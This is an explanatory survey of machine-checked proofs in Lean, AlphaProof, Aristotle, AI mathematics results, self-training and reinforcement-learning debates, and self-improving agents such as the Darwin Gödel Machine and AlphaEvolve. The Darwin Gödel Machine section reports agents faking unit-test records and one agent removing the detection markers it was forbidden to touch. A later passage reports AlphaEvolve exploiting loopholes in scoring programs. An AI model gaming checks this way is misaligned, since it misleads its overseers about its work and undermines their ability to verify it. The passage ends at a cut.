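Tactics can be long and complicated programs, but nobody has to trust them. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) explains that Lean first works through the tactics, recording goals and errors, and then its kernel checks the finished proof. The kernel is a small program that rejects any bad term a faulty tactic builds. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026) adds that users can export a proof and check it with an independent program.

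Proofs also build on earlier ones. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds a large body of checked mathematics. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives this as the main reason for using Lean, and says that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can now use Lean to check their own papers.

### Why more attempts keep helping

A proof checker has a false accept rate close to zero, which removes the precision ceiling described earlier. This helps most on hard problems. Suppose a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts. If a verifier accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones, only 9% of the proofs it accepts are correct, and more attempts don't raise that share. With no false accepts, the model has a 63% chance of having a correct proof accepted within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000.

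The Nemotron system judged proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. To get close to a proof checker's reliability, it used a strict acceptance rule, which rejected most of the correct proofs and still accepted a few wrong ones.

Lean also rejects many sound arguments, because a model has to write out every detail in a formal language, including steps a mathematician would skip. The model may have the right idea and still fail to write code that compiles. It then needs more attempts, but they aren't wasted as they would be if the verifier accepted wrong answers.

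Lean's error messages make the next attempt easier because they give the line where the proof went wrong, the goal at that point and the reason for the mismatch. A low score from a reward model doesn't show where the error is. Lean also confirms the steps before the error, since, as Kim and Yun point out, a step without an error is logically valid even if the proof as a whole fails. Unlike a process reward model, Lean needs no labelled examples to check a step.

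Kim and Yun used these judgments in training. When a proof failed, they gave one reward to the steps before the first error and another to those from the error onwards. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, rose from 56.7% before training to 59.2% after it. On the harder ProofNet set, its score stayed at about 19%. Some of the MiniF2F gain could come from the extra training itself rather than from the step rewards. However, Kim and Yun report that step rewards also beat rewards for the final result alone in most settings.

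A valid step can still be useless. For example, a model could swap the two terms of a sum and then swap them back, and Lean would accept both steps. A search therefore also needs a learned estimate of which goals are promising.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a learned estimate of this kind with Lean. The team announced its results in 2024 and published the method the following year in *Nature*, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The system works as follows:

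1. Translate. A language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean statements. It translated each one in many ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements.
2. Search. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how hard the remaining goals are. A tree search in the style of AlphaZero tries the tactics in Lean, looking for a proof or a disproof of the statement.
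3. Train. The network learns from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, and then guides the next round of search.
4. Adapt. If a problem remains unsolved, the system generates a large number of variants of it, such as special cases and more general versions. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 on the variants and the original together.

Translation errors do little harm in the first three steps. If the language model mistranslates a problem, it produces a different formal statement, but a proof of that statement is still valid to learn from. Only a problem that somebody wants solved has to be translated correctly.

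The last step addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning discussed earlier with DeepSeek-R1, which is that the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The system may not solve a very hard problem in any practical number of attempts. Some variants of the problem are easier, and by proving those the network can learn techniques that the original also needs. This training happens while the system is working on the problem, so it counts as inference-time compute even though it changes the weights.

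At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one in the contest, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. But some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

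### Aristotle

AlphaProof reasoned almost entirely in formal steps. *Aristotle* (2025), a report from the company Harmonic, describes a system that also plans in ordinary mathematical language. A language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas (small intermediate results) that each have a short proof, and translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean. If Lean reports errors in a translation, the model uses the error messages to correct it. A formal search then tries to prove the lemmas and use them to prove the theorem.

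If the theorem is still unproved, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones, either to correct the plan or to break it into smaller steps.

The informal proofs usually contain gaps, and some of the lemmas are mistranslated. These errors waste effort, but they can't make the result wrong as long as the final theorem is stated correctly. The search won't find a proof of a false lemma, and a true lemma that differs from the intended one is at worst useless.

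Aristotle's search is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search that merges positions that differ only superficially. One tactic can split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. Aristotle therefore chooses the most promising tactic but works first on the hardest goal it creates, because proofs of the others are useless if that one can't be proved. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, and if it succeeds, it can safely abandon the branch. Beam search, by contrast, often has to drop a branch because of an unreliable score.

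Aristotle can also retrain itself during an attempt. It trains on records of its searches on the theorem and all the lemmas, then tries again. Before the 2025 olympiad, this let it solve problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same amount of search, though the report gives no figures for the effect. Retraining was especially useful with unfamiliar definitions, for which the library had few results.

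Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, a gold-medal result, with machine-checked solutions. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also reached gold with formal proofs. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level that year in ordinary language, so a proof checker wasn't necessary to solve problems this hard. It did remove the need for anyone to judge the proofs. Without a checker, people may have to choose among a model's attempts. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents its model's answers to a set of research problems in early 2026, and people chose some of those answers as the best of a few attempts.

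### Open problems in 2026

In 2026 these methods moved from competitions to research. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the company that built it, says it has in some cases solved an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours.

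At the start of August, OpenAI released results that solve or make substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model found the arguments first and formalised them afterwards. Lean therefore certified these results but did not guide the search for them.

A much larger release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. In one of the manuscripts, the model proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real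 part above 7/8. This was the first result to rule out zeros in a whole strip of the region where the Riemann hypothesis was still open.

About 45% of the papers OpenAI released came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A proof checker catches this kind of mistake, but the three withdrawals are only one example because they all resulted from the same error.

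OpenAI has not fully explained how the model worked. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether it wrote each proof in one go and had Lean check it afterwards, or went back and forth between writing and checking. If the model wrote the proofs without Lean, the results are evidence for long reasoning, and Lean's contribution was to show which of them could be trusted.

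On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every minus sign becomes a plus. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size n of the matrix. The proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent. In August, OpenAI had proved a lower bound of order n⁴/log n for formulas, a restricted kind of circuit, and that is still polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the new bounds for general circuits as

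exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) for Anthropic and exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) for OpenAI,

where Ω means "at least a constant times". A polynomial n^k equals exp(k × log n), so any power of log n above 1 eventually outgrows it. Both bounds are still far below the best known method, which takes about 2ⁿ operations.

Both papers came with formal versions in Lean. Anthropic's has 324 files and about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs appeared about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps.

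### What is known about the compute

The public figures mostly cover successes. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions for its ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices of its Sol model. Willison (2026) read the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. TheHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If that were true, and if each failure cost as much as a success, the average cost per solution would be $10,000 instead of $200.

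The October release is better documented. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chat service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The model made progress on about one problem in eleven. If each failure cost as much as a success, the total cost per success would be about $1,100 to $11,000. The real figure could be higher if failed attempts run until their budget is exhausted, or lower if they stop early.

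An average can also obscure cases that took much longer. OpenAI states that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. We also can't infer the number of attempts from the length of a formal proof, even one with 73,000 lines of Lean.

### Errors in the formal statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

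```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will therefore never accept a proof of it. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof. Subtraction is a common source of such errors. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a theorem that revenue minus cost is never negative has a trivial proof, even for a company that loses money.

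A system that searches hard for proofs is likely to find such loopholes, since a badly stated problem can be much easier than the real one. The false accepts then come from the statement rather than the proof, and a larger search won't remove them. One precaution is to have experts settle the statements before any system starts work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected its 68 open problems, which are associated with Paul Erdős and written in Lean. AI systems have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

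Checking a statement is easy if it is short and uses established definitions. The formal version of the zeta-function result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Other statements depend on many new definitions. A proposed formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that an AI system wrote.

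In that case, Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The classification states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If one of the listed groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false, so it could not be proved. But a proof doesn't rule out errors that make a theorem easier to prove, such as an assumption that nothing can satisfy.

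The formal theorem may also be narrower than the claim in the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI released six papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. The papers also state that there are infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that this goes beyond the theorem Lean checked.

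In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could do this, because every later theorem that uses it inherits the mistake.

### Axioms, and the checker itself

Every proof rests on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but a user can add others, including false ones that make any statement provable. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and lets unfinished work compile with a warning. One command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`. Harmonic counts a problem as solved only if the proof contains no `sorry`. OpenAI's August release lists the axioms behind each of its theorems,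 according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

Running a proof checker can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines of code when the company asked a mathematician at Xena to look at it. The mathematician's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Isolating such code while it runs is also wise, because a program written by an AI system could in principle delete the user's files.

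The kernel can also have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of a soundness bug, an error that could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Such bugs are rare, and a second checker written by other people is unlikely to share them. But a system that makes millions of attempts and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one is good at finding such bugs. The false accept rate is therefore very low but not zero.

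### Questions without a formal statement

A proof checker cannot help with a question that nobody can state as a theorem. Finding out whether a medical treatment works requires observations. Judging how well a translation reads, or which of two job applicants a company should hire, depends partly on criteria that have no agreed definition. Even within mathematics, Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting or that its proof is easy to understand.

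Many practical questions have a part that can be formalised. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a certain load if the steel has a certain strength and the wind stays below a certain speed. The proof makes those assumptions explicit, but only measurements can show whether they hold.

### Verified software

Programs are easier to formalise than most things because they are already written in an exact language. A developer writes a specification, which is a theorem about what the program does, and then proves it. Unlike unit tests, a proof covers every input, so an attempt to prove the earlier list function correct would have exposed its bug.

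Machine-checked proofs worked on real systems long before language models could help. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the original program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers with random programs. They found errors in every ordinary compiler, including in the middle stages that optimise the code. In CompCert, where those stages are covered by the proof, they found no wrong results from them in six years of processor time. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

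The difficulty was the amount of human work required. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues verified the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. By 2026, AI systems were writing far longer proofs. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 65 times as many lines as the seL4 proof, although line counts in different proof languages are only roughly comparable, and a proof about numbers raises different problems from a proof about a working operating system. Still, proof length is much less of an obstacle than it was.

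Writing the specification is harder to automate. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that its output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and Lean would accept the proof. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for a sorting program, but nobody has a complete list of requirements for a web browser or a hospital's records system, and a proof doesn't cover requirements missing from the specification. An AI system that had to prove that a change to its own code was an improvement would face the same difficulty, since someone would first have to define "improvement" exactly.

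## Turning verified results into a stronger model or agent

Most systems collect results that have passed a check, train a model on them, and measure whether the new model does better. Few try to prove that a change to themselves is an improvement.

### Expert iteration

Expert iteration is a loop that alternates search with training. Search finds better answers than a model gives unaided, training teaches the model to give those answers directly, and the next search starts from the improved model. AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example. Its network reads a Go position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The system repeats four steps:

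1. Search. Before each move, a tree search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations. The share of visits each move receives gives a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. Play. The system picks moves according to π until the game ends, and records the result z as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
3. Learn. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
4. Compare. The new network replaces the old one only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it.

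Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training reduces in step 3 is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a),

where the sum runs over the moves a. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, but the search, after looking ahead, spends 60% of its visits on it. Training moves the network's 10% towards 60%. The next search then considers that move early and can use its simulations to look further along the same line of play.

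The loop can continue only while search plays better than the network alone, as it always did in AlphaGo Zero. After 40 days of training, the full system had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without search had 3,055. A 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four. Go also provides a perfect verifier, since the rules determine who has won.

### Training language models on checked answers

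The simplest way for a language model to search is to sample several attempts and keep those that pass a check. STaR, a method from 2022, turns this into a loop. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model writes a solution to each training problem, and a program compares the answer with the known one or runs unit tests. Fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the solutions that passed, and the improved model tries the problems again.

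STaR discards failed solutions, but V-STaR also uses them, training a verifier on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Hosseini and colleagues ran three rounds with 16 attempts per problem per round, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models. In the final test, the verifier chose among 64 attempts. Accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher than with earlier methods on mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on code. The comparison with STaR favors V-STaR, because STaR's model had only one attempt per test problem.

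Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards runs the same loop more continuously, updating the weights after every batch so that the attempts always come from a recent version of the model. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so progress on hard problems can be very slow. With 16 attempts per problem, 81% of groups contain at least one success if the model solves the problem 10% of the time, but only 1.6% do if it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts.

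### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge its own attempts and train on those it accepts. This helps only if the accepted attempts are better than the average attempt. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f weighted by g) − J(f).

Here f is the model that writes the attempts, g is the verifier, and J is the average score. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when checking its answers, accepts all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted answers then make up 58% of the total (40% right and 18% wrong). Of these, 69% are right, so the gap is 29 points. If training could make the model's answers match the accepted ones exactly, its accuracy would rise to 69%.

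The effect of the next round depends on whether the model accepts the same wrong answers each time. If it accepts a random 30% of its wrong answers in each round, a second round would raise accuracy to 88%. If it always accepts the same ones, the first round removes every mistake it can recognise, and the gap falls to zero.

Song and colleagues found something close to the second case. They repeatedly trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own accepted answers to GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds, and larger models were no slower to reach that point. Coverage with many attempts also fell over the rounds, perhaps because the models rejected rare correct answers and training then made those answers less likely.

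The first gap varied greatly in size between tasks. Very small models had almost no gap, even on questions they could sometimes answer. On trivia questions, a Qwen2 model with 72 billion parameters was right 41% of the time, but checking its own answers added less than a percentage point. The same model solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on Sudoku, although checking a finished grid takes only a few simple comparisons. A task that is easy to verify in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to verify.

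Later work traced how the gap opens and closes for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. With enough exposure, most also learned to produce it, and the gap closed. Training on unrelated facts then damaged production more than recognition, which reopened the gap. After training on a changed fact, models gave the new answer but often accepted both the old and the new one as true.

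These results are compatible with the lack of a gap on trivia. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models to judge answers that someone else had supplied. Self-improvement needs the right answer to appear among the model's own attempts, so a model that recognises the right name but never writes it has no correct answer to select.

### Training on a majority vote

A system can treat the model's most common answer as correct instead of asking for a judgment on each attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to set the reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned 1 if its answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

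At first this worked almost as well as training with the true answers. The model's peak accuracy on held-out competition problems was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. With the hardest set, a collection of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

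Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate using true answers for 1% of the problems. The second was to take votes only from the original model and keep the resulting answers fixed throughout training. This was stable and worked about as well as updating the votes, so most of the benefit probably came from information already in the original model's votes. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse for at least three passes through the data. The first two don't remove the underlying limit, because neither provides a way to detect when a confident majority is wrong.

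### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds, even when the reward is based on true answers. It may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but in mathematics, programming and problems with images, the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

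A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 60% but lowers the rate on B to 0.01%, because the model now more often uses a style of solution that suits A. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model has a 92% chance of solving B at least once, compared with 2.5% for the trained model.

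Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could solve nearly all the problems the trained models could, and that they assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning traces, did raise coverage above the base model's, whether the models were given few attempts or many.

One reply is that coverage gives the base model credit for lucky guesses. When *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* counted only attempts whose reasoning was also right, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The paper also explains why a reward for answers alone should improve reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right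 answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. For large groups, the average advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is

(1 − c) × (α − β) ÷ σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is larger than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But if c is zero, there is no sound reasoning to reinforce. The measurements also depend on the kind of language-model judge whose weaknesses came up earlier. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

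More recent measurements mostly support the view that ordinary training improves reliability. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their base models, which already wrote long reasoning traces. It separated three sources of gain: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model had failed in all eight of its attempts, each of which it finished. Finishing accounted for 82% of the change with limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. When the base models had room to finish, the trained models were right somewhat more often. Newly solved problems, minus those that only the base model could solve, added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. The difference held up on closer inspection for 3.5% of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved.

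*What Broke & Why* (2026) provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Training raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy on one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its coverage with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%, a difference of one problem in a set of 30.

Training can produce a large gain by changing few decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with the original on 120 AIME problems. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the improvement. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5%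 of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Training can therefore improve first attempts with less loss of variety, although this method has to run both models for every token.

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from experiments that control what the base model knows. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt but not coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, coverage of longer problems rose by up to 42 points. An answer counted only if every step was right, so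 lucky guesses can't explain the gain. Training on problems far beyond the model's range didn't bring the same benefit. The models also learned to apply their skills in a different setting if it had made up 1% of their original training data, but not if it had made up 0.1%.

A model that can perform each step of a task may still fail to learn the whole task through reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested three small language models on tasks that combine simple operations. Some versions could perform every operation reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples of the combinations gave reinforcement learning something to reward, and large gains followed.

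*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to ordinary competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, the researchers looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them. They then trained the model on these solutions before the next stretch of reinforcement learning. Across five models, average coverage with 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method got past the limit with outside help, because the teacher supplied information that the model lacked. A developer whose model is already the strongest would need another source of such information.

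Easier combinations may be one such source. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on problems made by joining two others did better on problems made by joining three than models trained on single problems. Average accuracy was 69% rather than 40% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78% rather than 58% for one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) likewise found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles, using arrangements of steps that were absent from their training. But another study of combined skills, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), found that reinforcement learning mainly improved the first attempt. When models had many attempts, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well.

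Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that standard reinforcement learning can't reach an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. But a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is how many attempts a developer can run. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts is out of reach at first, but may become reachable after the model learns easier problems that share its steps. The controlled experiments show that this can happen, though results from the released models suggest that it has usually been a small part of the gain on familiar kinds of mathematics. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the developers of the strongest models publish little about their training runs, so its share of the gain in those models is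 unknown.

### Proving that a change helps

"Proof-checked self-improvement" can refer to two different things. In AlphaProof, a proof checker confirms the theorems that the model trains on, but nothing proves that the training will make the model better. The Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would change itself only after proving that the change would help.

A Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own program, what its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that defines what it should achieve. One part of the program acts in the world. Another part searches for a new program together with a proof that

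expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search.

When it finds such a pair, the machine installs the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs. The right-hand side of the inequality accounts for the possibility of finding something better later, so the machine won't accept a small improvement that would block a larger one. Schmidhuber proved that any switch it makes is optimal in this sense, provided the formal description is correct.

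A proof checker can confirm that a new sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps. The machine would still have to prove that the time saved increases its expected utility. For a change to a neural network's weights, it is infeasible to prove even that the network will write better software. The proof would need an exact definition of "better", and it would have to connect billions of numbers to behaviour on requests that nobody can list in advance.

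Some useful changes can't be proved useful. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that his Gödel machine must ignore improvements it can't prove.

Another difficulty arises when the machine considers a successor that will also act on proofs. Call its formal system T. The machine can't predict every proof its successor will find, so it would help if the machine could rely on the general principle that every statement T proves is true. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. It states that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T can prove S itself. So if T could prove the principle for every statement, it could prove that 0 = 1.

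Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A machine can get around it by using a stronger formal system than its successor, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the last. The obstacle applies to blanket trust in a successor's future proofs, so a machine can still check one particular proof about one particular change.

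### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a coding agent that edits its own program. The language model inside the agent stays the same. What changes is the code around it, such as its tools, its instructions and the way it organises its work. The system keeps an archive of agents, which begins with one simple agent, and repeats these steps:

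1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have the parent study records of its failures, propose a change to its own code, and write it.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. Two simpler versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to the agent didn't improve the process of changing it. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. The archive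 helped because some ancestors of the best agent had scored below their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Choosing the highest scorer among many agents exaggerates the gain somewhat, but luck can't explain 30 points. The SWE-bench run also took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

Agents also found ways to pass tests without doing the work. Some wrote fake records of unit tests they had not run. When the researchers asked the system to reduce these false reports, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect them, which its instructions forbade. The researchers noticed because they could read the history of changes. A Gödel machine could make the same kind of error if its utility function rewarded having fewer detected false reports, because removing the detector would then provably increase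 its utility.

The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses parents differently. An agent that scores well on programming tasks doesn't necessarily produce good descendants, so the system estimates each agent's promise from the results of all its descendants. It found better agents than its predecessor in less computing time. An agent it developed with the small model GPT-5 mini also worked well with GPT-5, matching the best verified human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite.

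### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) applies a similar loop to programs other than the agent itself. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database, shows them to Gemini models with their scores, and asks for changes. It runs each new program and stores the promising ones for later prompts. The models' weights don't change, so whatever the system learns is in the database.

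On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The standard method, which applies Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49. When the team removed the database and had the models repeatedly modify only the starting program, results were clearly worse on both tasks tested.

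AlphaEvolve also improved the computing systems that Google uses to build its models. A new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another change made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, so a model is speeding up the training of its successors. However, the team called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

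AlphaEvolve's weak point is the evaluation function. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it readily exploited loopholes in their scoring programs. For example, if a program allowed for small rounding errors, AlphaEvolve could find an arrangement that scored well only because of that allowance. They had to make the checks stricter, using exact arithmetic where possible.

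### TTT-Discover

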